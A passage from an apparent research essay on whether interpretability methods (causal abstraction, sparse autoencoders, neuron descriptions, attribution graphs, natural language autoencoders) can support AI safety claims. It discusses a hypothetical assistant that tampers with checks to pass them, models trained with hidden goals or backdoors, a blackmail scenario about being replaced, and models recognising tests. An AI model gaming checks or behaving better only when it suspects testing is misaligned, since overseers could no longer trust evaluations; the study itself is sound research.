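Evidence from language models is mixed on whether circuits are unique. He and colleagues compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same design that differed from one another only in their random starting point. They looked for the smallest set of attention heads that carried the answer to the task about who received something. GPT-2 small needed three heads. In each of the other models, exactly one pair of the 144 heads was enough. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups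 of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. That is mildly encouraging for ordinary questions, but safety claims are often about a model's behaviour in borderline cases.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

In the XOR experiment, the researchers limited the kinds of alignment map they considered. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a limit, the test excludes almost nothing. Any algorithm that solves a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, at least for swaps between values that real inputs produce.

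The theorem rests on five assumptions. First, the possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Second, different inputs must produce different activations at every layer. Third, for each possible output, every layer must have some state that leads to it. Fourth, the network must have enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm. Fifth, the network must solve the task. Most of these are plausible for language models. The researchers prove that the second holds almost surely for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice.

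If every input produces a distinct pattern of activation, a flexible enough map between the network and the algorithm can act as a lookup table. For any swap, the table can list a pattern that makes the network produce the output the algorithm would have produced. The map then performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network, much as someone free to choose any codebook can "decode" any message into any other.

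The theorem shows that such a map exists but doesn't guarantee that anyone could find it, so Sutter, Minder and colleagues tried to find one. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and a simple algorithm for working out who received something. With a flexible map, the algorithm scored 100% on models whose weights were still random. Those models couldn't do the task, so the score can't have reflected a learned procedure. In another experiment, on a small untrained network and a task about whether pairs of inputs match, the most flexible map scored over 80%.

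The map scored low when the researchers tested it on names that weren't used in the search. It had apparently learned something about particular names instead of a general way of reading the network's state. This result makes the problem look less hopeless, because testing on new names exposed a false explanation that testing on new sentences with the same names had not.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A linear map can only take weighted sums of activations, so it may miss variables that the network stores in a more complicated way. But a map flexible enough to find those variables may also appear to find ones that the network doesn't contain.

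### Replies to the uniqueness problem

Most researchers use only linear maps, which is reasonable if networks store variables linearly. There is some evidence that they do. In the largest Pythia model, the score with a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's performance during training, while a flexible map scored nearly 100% from the start. Sutter, Minder and colleagues find this suggestive but admit that they can't formally justify the inference. The linear score was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may partly learn the task itself. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet shown that a large pretrained language model stores a causal variable non-linearly, though small networks trained to repeat sequences do.

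But linear maps can produce false explanations too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model that chooses between "is" and "are" by whether the subject is singular or plural. One added neuron registers whether the subject is a man or a woman, but it has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything.

A linear map can still make gender appear to control the verb. Let g be −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and let n be −1 for singular and 1 for plural. Suppose the map describes the network's state by g and n − g. For "the man", both g and n are −1, so n − g is 0. If we insert g = 1 from a sentence about a woman and keep n − g at 0, converting back gives n = 1, and the model writes "are". The gender neuron has no effect on the verb, but changing g while keeping n − g fixed also changes n, which does control the verb.

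In this case the mistake is easy to catch, since the model never writes "the woman are" without interference. It would be harder if the false rule fitted the model's normal behaviour. Sutter, Yao and colleagues report that distributed alignment search, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, found such "parasite features" in real models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that matching an algorithm under interventions is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be accurate.

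Another reply is to prefer simpler explanations and simpler maps. Researchers had the same argument earlier about probes, small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations, and never settled how complex a probe should be. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They suggest also requiring researchers to show that the parts an explanation leaves out have no causal effect, which is close to conditional irrelevance.

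Simplicity is more useful when combined with controls. An evaluator can run the same search on an untrained copy of the network, and should distrust any method that scores as well there. The evaluator can also test the map on names, file types or languages that the search didn't use. These checks take little work compared with finding the map, and together they would have exposed the perfect scores on random models. They wouldn't detect every parasite feature, since a trained model may contain misleading directions that an untrained one lacks.

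A less strict reply is that explanations don't have to be unique if they let people predict and control a system. Engineers use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same motions. By this standard, Huang and colleagues' mechanisms are useful even if other mechanisms would score equally well.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, answer that an explanation's success on one set of inputs doesn't show that it will succeed on another. They cite edits to a model's stored facts that stopped working when someone rephrased the question, and steering methods that became unreliable on new kinds of input. If two explanations have done equally well so far but disagree about new inputs, someone who cares only about prediction still has to find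 out which is right.

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state exactly which causal question they have tested. They distinguish three, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In a study of refusal, for example, finding that a pattern of activation predicts refusals establishes a correlation. Finding that changing the pattern changes how often the model refuses establishes an average effect on the tested prompts. Neither finding establishes that a different pattern would have made the model refuse a particular harmful request that it accepted. To establish that, researchers would also have to specify what else would have stayed the same.

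A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers found that about half could be read as saying more than the evidence supported. Often the experiment had shown only that changing a component was enough to change a behaviour, but the paper called that component "the" circuit for the behaviour. The figure is rough because it depends on how readers interpret verbs such as "encodes". The difference between a component that can cause a behaviour and the only one that can matters in a safety case, because removing one component that can cause tampering may leave other mechanisms that can also cause it.

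### When rival explanations matter

Rival explanations don't undermine a safety claim if they agree, within the claim's tolerance, about the hazardous outcome in every case the claim covers. For example, a network that adds three numbers might compute a + b first or b + c first. If both explanations imply that it adds correctly, someone who relies only on its answers doesn't need to know which is true.

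The agreement may not extend beyond the tested inputs. Suppose the network stores any partial sum above 15 as 15. With inputs up to 7, no partial sum exceeds 14, so both orders give correct answers. On (9, 8, 1), adding the first two numbers first gives 15 + 1 = 16, while adding the last two first gives 9 + 9 = 18. A claim about the network therefore has to specify the order if it covers inputs up to 10, but not if it covers only inputs up to 7.

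Explanations that are equivalent for a release decision may place a rule against tampering in different attention heads. An engineer who wants to monitor that rule may still need to choose between the explanations.

For a release decision, evaluators only have to exclude the explanations that would make the claim false, and He and colleagues give a formula for the minimum number of trials this takes. Let D be the average amount of information that one trial gives for telling the real mechanism apart from the most similar mechanism that would make the claim false. To certify the claim with an error probability of at most α, an evaluator needs on average at least

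log(1/α) / D

trials. With α at 5% and D at 0.01, that is about 300. If D is zero, no number of trials is enough. The researchers give an example of two networks with identical outputs for every input at the relevant delay but different internal connections. No number of these input-output tests can separate the two, but recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

The same difficulty could arise with the repair assistant. One explanation is that it applies the rule against tampering to every job, and another is that it applies the rule only when a job looks like a test. If evaluators swap activations only between jobs that look like tests, both explanations can score perfectly, because the swaps never change whether a job looks like a test, which is the variable that distinguishes them.

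Evaluators could instead record activations from real customers' jobs and insert them into test jobs at the location that seems to register signs of testing. If the second explanation is right, the assistant should then apply the rule less often. This could reveal a problem that ordinary tests miss, but the result still depends on the alignment map. If tampering appears, the map may have tied signs of testing to an unrelated direction that causes tampering, as it tied gender to the verb. If nothing changes, the evaluators may have picked the wrong location.

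## Explanations in terms of neurons, features and circuits

Evaluators who want to find where a repair assistant registers signs of testing have to decide what kind of part to look for. Neurons are the obvious candidates because they are the units its designers built into the network. But for several years, most researchers considered individual neurons nearly useless for this purpose and looked for learned features instead. In late 2026, some of them argued that this had been a mistake.

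### Why researchers gave up on neurons

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. The best-known example, from an image model, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. Cammarata recalls two results from 2023 in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Anthropic researchers scored neurons in a small model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Researchers on an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by their most generous measure.

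The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. Suppose a network has two neurons, whose activations can be negative, and three concepts to keep track of. Training could assign each concept a direction, 120° from the other two:

A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a concept, a later layer multiplies the two activations by the numbers in that concept's direction, adds the products and replaces a negative total with zero. If only B is present, the reading is 1 for B and 0 for A and C. If A and B are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and A and B each have a reading of 0.5, which is weaker but still usable. If all three are present, the activations cancel out and every reading is 0. So the arrangement works as long as the concepts rarely occur together.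 But the first neuron responds to all three concepts, so nobody could tell from that neuron alone which one is present.

### How a sparse autoencoder extracts features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to separate such mixtures. It turns a list of activations, x, into a much longer list of feature activations, f, most of which are zero. It then tries to rebuild the original list from them:

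f = max(0, W·x + b)

rebuilt x = V·f + c

Training sets the weights W and V and the offsets b and c so as to minimise

(error in rebuilding x)² + λ · (sum of the feature activations)

The second term penalises using many features at once, and λ determines how heavily. In the example, an autoencoder with three features could learn the directions A, B and C. When only B was present, only the second feature would be active, and the autoencoder would rebuild (−0.5, 0.87) exactly. Researchers label each feature by looking at the passages that activate it most.

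Features do seem easier to label than neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* compares 100 random features with 100 random neurons from Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and finds the features easier to interpret on average. When the researchers inspected smaller samples by hand, the neurons were typically active in several unrelated contexts.

Fidelity is harder to establish, because nobody has a list of the true features to compare with. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by creating artificial data from features they had chosen. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data.

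In the two-neuron example, an autoencoder with four features, one for the positive and one for the negative values of each neuron, would rebuild every possible state perfectly without having a feature for B or C. The penalty on active features makes that solution less likely but doesn't guarantee that training will find the right one. So a developer who reports that an autoencoder captures most of what a layer does has not shown that it found most of the concepts in that layer.

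### Google DeepMind's negative results

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether these features were useful for detecting harmful requests, using a chat version of Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters. They compared classifiers built from the features with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations fitted to labelled examples. They expected a classifier that used a few meaningful features to handle unfamiliar requests better than the probe, because it would have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns.

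The training set contained 4,046 prompts, some with jailbreaks (wordings designed to get past a model's refusals). The researchers tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with different jailbreaks. These test prompts included harmless ones that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

The linear probe was nearly perfect on both sets. A classifier using the single best feature couldn't fit the training set. A classifier using about 20 features fitted the training set and worked on similar prompts, but was clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

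The most worrying result for a safety claim was that a linear probe applied to the autoencoder's reconstructed activations did worse on unfamiliar prompts than one applied to the original activations. The autoencoder was apparently discarding information about harmful intent. Alternatively, the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, and the probe may have combined many other concepts. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right.

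The features did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The researchers removed these differences before the comparison, which may have helped the linear probe, since it could otherwise have relied on them.

The team gave research on sparse autoencoders lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. Other groups had obtained similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that autoencoders sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but that adding them to a collection of simpler methods did not consistently improve performance. Researchers at Anthropic, however, had found that classifiers built on features could compete with those built on raw activations at detecting prompts about bioweapons, though using features added considerable complexity.

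In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues reply that most of the failures involve acting on concepts that researchers already know, whereas autoencoders are best at finding concepts that nobody has thought of. This defence is reasonable, because evaluators who suspect that the repair assistant detects tests can label some examples and train a probe, but they can't do this for a hazard they haven't imagined. But an autoencoder can reveal such a hazard only if it has a feature for that hazard, which makes missing features a more serious problem.

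### Attribution graphs

A list of features doesn't show how a model uses them. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing their interactions, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe. They train features to predict what the model's blocks of neurons output, instead of to rebuild the activations at one place. A network of such features is called a transcoder. For any one prompt, they then

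1. run the model with the features in place of its neurons, copying the original model's attention patterns, which determine what information moves between tokens;
2. add an error term wherever the features' output differs from the neurons' output;
3. calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, by multiplying its activation by the strength of the connection between them;
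4. remove the features and connections that matter least to the answer.

The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from prompt to answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, using 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The answer alone doesn't show whether the model worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or had memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

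In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin", but the Dallas features also connected directly to "Austin". The researchers then tested the graph on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". These results are good evidence that the two-step route through Texas exists and affects the answer.

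A graph leaves out a great deal of the model's computation. In a small test model, the features without error terms produced the same most likely next token as the neurons on 50% of prompts. This figure may understate the match on easy text, because Ameisen and colleagues excluded prompts on which the model was wrong or very confident. Adding the error terms makes the outputs match exactly, but nobody can interpret those terms, and matching outputs don't guarantee matching mechanisms. Removing the less important features makes a graph about ten times smaller but loses about 20% of the behaviour it explains. Even then, hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections can remain.

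The graphs also don't explain attention. They show what information moved between tokens, but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues found that when the model completed the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" appeared to have almost no influence, and they suspect it acted mainly through attention patterns. If the repair assistant tampers because an attention head sometimes fails to retrieve the rule against tampering, a graph could show that the rule is missing but not why the head failed to retrieve it.

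Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The published examples come from that quarter. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe how researchers from several organisations have since replicated and extended the method, so the successes are probably not limited to one laboratory.

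The method has supported at least one conclusion relevant to safety. Researchers trained a version of the model to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting known biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One bias favoured chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate". The graph showed that features for the biases were active, and Lindsey and colleagues found them active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, even when no bias was relevant. Suppressing these features changed the answer to "vegetables". But the graph attributed more of the original answer to ordinary recipe features, so an investigator who explained it only by the hidden goal would have missed the larger contribution.

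### The return to neurons

Training millions of features takes a lot of compute, and it would be unnecessary if neurons were readable. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that they are, and that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. One of the main test cases was the image model InceptionV1, where researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements, keeping the size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. In versions with fewer neurons, each neuron covered a broader concept, such as cars in general instead of one kind of car, whereas superposition would predict that neurons took on unrelated concepts.

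For language models, Cammarata gives preliminary estimates from Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Roughly 90% of these have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Many neurons that look polysemantic seem to have expanded from a single concept. One responded to the letter sequence "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still be counted, and on what counts as a single job.

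*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence from another Qwen model, a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of activations in those blocks to zero, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. A second model used these descriptions to predict whether a neuron would activate on a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the comparison passages were random text.

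Distinguishing a passage from random text is fairly easy, so a description that said only "legal writing" might pass even if it left out what the neuron does with legal writing. In a stricter test, the researchers switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from its description. This undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. The descriptions therefore capture most of what the neurons do when strongly active, though the researchers add that some neurons really are polysemantic.

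Anthropic published a two-part study later the same month. The main idea of *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) is to look at what a neuron contributes as well as what activates it. Each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the running list for a token. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. The connection is that the neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases. Its automatic description, based on what activates it, doesn't mention John.

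Judged this way, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases sampled. The researchers also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but most of these represent concepts related to the fact. So an engineer may be able to understand how the repair assistant stores a rule even if no single neuron holds it.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests whether neurons are useful for safety work on models with public weights. The researchers or a Claude agent chose neurons based on their descriptions, the passages that activated them most, and the words they promoted.

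The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. This fits Google DeepMind's result that a trained probe is hard to beat when labels exist. But an evaluator can use neurons before anyone has collected examples of a new kind of harm.

To steer the model's behaviour, the researchers added a neuron's fixed contribution to the model's activations. This worked about as well as steering with directions found by training. The result shows that adding the contribution can change a behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on that neuron to produce it.

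Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models through further training. Some of these models had backdoors, behaviours that appear only after a trigger. Others had learned broad misbehaviour from narrow training, or had picked up traits from data that seemed unrelated to those traits. The auditing methods compared each neuron with the same neuron in the model before the further training. An outside assessor can make this comparison only if the developer provides the earlier version.

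### Whether networks have natural units

In Cammarata's view, neurons are the network's own building blocks and learned features are unnecessary. Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, summarises a finding from Cammarata's essay that sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of existing neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) provides some independent support, concluding that many transcoder features are essentially neurons. However, it also cites standard benchmarks on which learned features score as more interpretable than neurons. Those benchmarks mostly rate how well a description fits what activates a unit, which is the approach that missed "John".

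The strongest evidence on the other side concerns the number of neurons involved. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has so many more neurons that the number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The model that Tigges and colleagues studied needs about 12% of its active neurons by this measure, once the count includes a block they had left untouched.

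Both findings could be correct, because Cammarata estimates how clear individual neurons are, while inneratom-ai counts how many of them an explanation would have to combine. A few clear neurons may be enough for an engineer tracing one behaviour, but 286,000 per token are too many to read for someone who wants to know everything the assistant might do.

Other researchers doubt that a natural unit exists. Smith and colleagues say it is unclear whether models contain a set of "true concepts", and think an approximate description could still be good enough to detect deception. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues in *Slouching Towards Interpretability* that researchers don't yet have a clear account of where one circuit ends and another begins. Some methods don't divide a model into separate parts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente,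 Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that translate activations directly into sentences. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to decompose models completely and towards immediate safety work.

A safety claim doesn't require natural units. A coarse variable that passes the test of conditional irrelevance for tampering can be one neuron, a learned feature or a combination of both. Ameisen and colleagues note that one can also build attribution graphs from neurons. Neurons have the practical advantage that their number is known. An auditor can report having described 97% of a model's neurons, but can't give a similar percentage for features because nobody knows how many an autoencoder should have found.

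### From "this part does X" to "the model will not do Y"

Suppose an auditor describes 97% of the repair assistant's neurons, and none of the descriptions mentions tampering. If the assistant has a million neurons, 30,000 remain undescribed, and any of them might be involved in tampering. Even a complete list would not rule out tampering, because tampering may not need neurons of its own. An assistant that can find files, edit them and tell which change will make a check pass already has every ability that tampering requires. Similarly, the microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied could run Donkey Kong, although none of its transistors was specific to that game.

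Average measures of completeness are also a poor guide to rare behaviour. Suppose a model has an average loss of 2, so a 2.9% rise is 0.058. If a mechanism operates on one token in 100,000, and removing it adds 5 to the loss on that token, then removing it raises the average loss by only 0.00005. An explanation could leave out more than 1,000 such mechanisms without exceeding the 2.9% rise. The method that Tigges and colleagues used would keep a rare mechanism whose neurons became strongly active when it operated, but could lose one that worked through many weak activations.

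Descriptions also depend on the text that researchers examine. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a response to Goodfire's work, testingthewaters (2026) notes that researchers wanted interpretability partly to anticipate behaviour in situations nobody had tried. A neuron that responds to a secret trigger may get an innocent description if the trigger never appears in the sample. Tigges and colleagues partly address this problem, since their agents could write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of ten billion tokens. But the agents worked from the descriptions, so they would be less likely to find a trigger that a description omits.

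How much a clean search should reassure an auditor depends on how likely the search was to find the mechanism if it existed. If that probability is d, and the method raises no false alarms, finding nothing multiplies the odds that the mechanism exists by 1 − d. For an auditor who starts out thinking there is a 10% chance of a tampering mechanism, the results are:

| Chance of finding the mechanism if it exists | Chance that it exists after a clean search |
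|---|---|
| 8% | 9.3% |
| 25% | 7.7% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

The 8% is close to the share of known features that most autoencoders recovered in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, and the 25% is the share of prompts for which attribution graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight. Neither figure measures how often these methods find dangerous mechanisms, but they may help explain why Lindsey and colleagues say that finding no problem would justify only a "very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous.

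Auditors could estimate d by hiding behaviours in test models and counting how often a method finds them. The estimate would be too high if these behaviours are easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training. This seems likely where a short period of extra training has changed only a few neurons and the auditor can compare the model with its earlier version.

To show that a model lacks a mechanism, a developer needs an argument that also covers the parts of the model nobody has described. One approach is to treat all of those parts as a single block and show that no state the block can reach, under the conditions the claim covers, raises the chance of tampering above the tolerated rate. The developer doesn't need to understand what the block does to show this.

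Fine-grained evidence is much better at refuting claims of absence, because finding one working mechanism is enough. Shone and Dunlap examined models that developers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. The models scored lower on questions about the subject, but most of the methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining the neurons helped to show how. A developer who cited the lower scores as proof that a model no longer had the knowledge would therefore be wrong, and showing this did not require a complete inventory of the model's neurons.

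## Explanations in terms of beliefs, goals and character

People who worry about an AI system ask whether it meant to deceive someone, what it is trying to achieve, or whether it knew it was being tested, and they seldom ask about its neurons. Developers word many safety claims in these mental terms too, partly because they cover more than a list of acts can. For example, "It does not try to deceive users" applies even to lies that no evaluator has thought of. Mental terms also distinguish mistakes from strategies when the two look the same from outside.

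Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give an example from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the tool's different result. It may have overlooked that result, trusted its own arithmetic more, or wanted to hide the discrepancy. These explanations predict different behaviour in other cases, such as when the tool is right and the problem is too hard for the model to do unaided.

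### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of this way of describing machines in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). We can predict a chess computer's next move from its physics or its program, but it is usually far easier to assume that it wants to win, knows the position and will make a sensible move. More generally, we work out what a system ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, then predict that it will act rationally on both. Dennett thought that having beliefs and goals is little more than being reliably predictable in this way.

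The intentional stance requires no knowledge of the mechanism, so it is convenient for comparing models with different internals. But it doesn't help much when two sets of beliefs and goals fit the same record, as they do for the repair assistant's 300 clean jobs.

### Reading beliefs and goals from a network

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, groups Dennett's approach with others that interpret a system from its behaviour, and proposes also using the system's internals. The aim is to identify propositional attitudes, which are attitudes like belief or desire towards a proposition such as "it is hot outside".

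Finding features for single concepts is not enough to show what a system believes or wants. If the features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even knowing the whole proposition doesn't tell us the system's attitude towards it, since a system that represents a war may believe that one has started or may be trying to start one. An active feature for deception therefore doesn't show that a model intends to deceive, because the model may instead suspect that the user is lying.

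Chalmers's long-term goal is a "thought log", a running list of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, 80% confidence that a certain queen move would win, and then the goal of making that move. The log could never be complete, because a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, but it could be limited to the attitudes that are active or most relevant.

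Chalmers draws on two ideas from the philosophy of mind, information and use, to decide what an internal state represents. A state that represents cats should occur when there are cats about (information) and lead to behaviour that suits their presence (use). Researchers have tested both ideas on a network trained to play the board game Othello. They used a probe to read from the activations whether a given square held a black or a white piece. When they changed the activations from "black" to "white", the network chose moves that suited the altered board.

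Othello is an easy case because the researchers could use the board to check what the network ought to believe. They would have no equivalent reference for what a model wants. Chalmers concedes that existing probes mostly find states that resemble beliefs, and that nobody knows how to extend them to goals. This is a serious gap for safety because claims about a model's intentions are claims about its goals.

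Chalmers also distinguishes active attitudes, which a network would hold in its activations, from dormant ones, which it would hold in its weights. A sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France is dormant. So even a perfect log of the repair assistant's thoughts during 300 test jobs could omit a goal that none of those jobs had activated.

These explanations don't require settling whether AI systems have minds. Chalmers points out that a thermostat in some sense represents the current temperature and aims at another. A safety claim needs only this thin sense of "belief" and "goal", provided that the words help explain or predict what the system does.

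### When a mental description does some work

A mental description of a model is more than a metaphor if it predicts behaviour it wasn't based on, it corresponds to a state that researchers can find inside the model, and changing that state changes the behaviour as the description predicts. Dennett's account requires only prediction. The other two conditions are close to Chalmers's conditions of information and use.

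Suppose the repair assistant has tampered with the checks a few times by editing the files that contain them. One engineer says that it wants to pass the checks, and another says that it has a habit of editing those files when a check fails. They can test these explanations by making the files impossible to edit. If the assistant wants to pass, it will probably look for another way, such as writing code that recognises the checks' inputs and returns the expected answers. If it only has a habit, it will probably go back to fixing the fault or give up. A new way of cheating would be good evidence for the goal, and the engineers could then look for the state that represents the goal and try to change that state.

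### Natural language autoencoders

The method that probably comes closest to a thought log so far is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in May 2026. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations from a list of features, whereas this method rebuilds them from ordinary sentences. It works as follows:

1. Researchers run text through the model they want to study, whose weights stay fixed, and record the activations for one token at one layer. Call this list of numbers h.
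2. A second language model, the verbalizer, receives h in place of a word and writes a short description of it.
3. A third language model, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces its own list of numbers, h′.
4. Training adjusts the verbalizer and the reconstructor to reduce the difference between h and h′.

The researchers measure success by the share of the variation in activations that survives the round trip:

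share recovered = 1 − (average of ‖h − h′‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The reconstructors in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A description can score well without being true or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, and in early experiments some runs produced garbled text while the score rose. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on readable summaries and then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far. They then paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly each time, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

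The summaries introduce a different problem because another Claude model wrote them by imagining what a language model must be "thinking about" at a certain point in a text. The researchers admit that their prompt was leading. The verbalizer therefore began by learning to tell plausible stories about a model's thoughts. Later training made its descriptions more informative on questions with known answers, but sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the version for Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%.

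### What the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language long before the model used it, and often before the prompt contained any plausible clue. One user had mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. They began to suspect that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English and left the responses in the original language. They then found such examples in the training data.

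In the rigged-tool case, the descriptions mentioned deception only when the model wrote its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to mislead anyone. An attribution graph supported this by showing that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and drew on that answer more strongly than on the tool's result. Internal evidence like this can inform judgments about intent, although the verbalizer could have missed an earlier plan.

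The audit also looked for evaluation awareness that the model did not voice. In one test, the model learns that an engineer is about to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In the published example, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and never mentioned a test in its written reasoning. The descriptions of its activations, however, included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

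Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports how often the descriptions showed signs of awareness of being tested. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. They counted 16% of responses on a test of destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned a test there. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% in ordinary conversations with users.

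Nobody can directly check what a model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the measure changed when the belief should change. They had already found it higher on most tests than in real use. They then pushed the model's activations towards or away from the pattern that appears when a prompt contains a statement that it is a test. The measure rose and fell accordingly on all six evaluations where they tried both directions. They also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. The measure fell or stayed the same on every one, though several of the falls were small enough to be due to chance.

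Together these checks are fairly strong evidence that the method detects something related to the model's suspicion that it is being tested. The percentages are less reliable. Each response has 50 descriptions, so a false alarm on one description in 1,000 would flag about 5% of responses. The researchers estimated the background rate for coding from 50 real sessions. The method flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations. That result is compatible with a true rate as high as 14%, close to the 16% on the destructive-coding test. The method can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer responses than the number in which the model voiced suspicion, apparently because the 50 tokens rarely came from the passage where the model did so.

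"Awareness" also has several meanings here. Some descriptions were about a task matching the SWE-bench format, which a model could recognise much as a student recognises an exam question. Recognising the format is different from believing that someone is checking whether it will misbehave, and only that belief gives the model an obvious reason to behave better than usual.

The larger gap for a safety claim is that these checks don't test how the belief affects conduct. They meet the condition of finding an internal state, but they don't show that Opus 4.6 would have blackmailed the engineer if it had thought the situation was real. cheema made a similar complaint about the later audit of Mythos 5.2.

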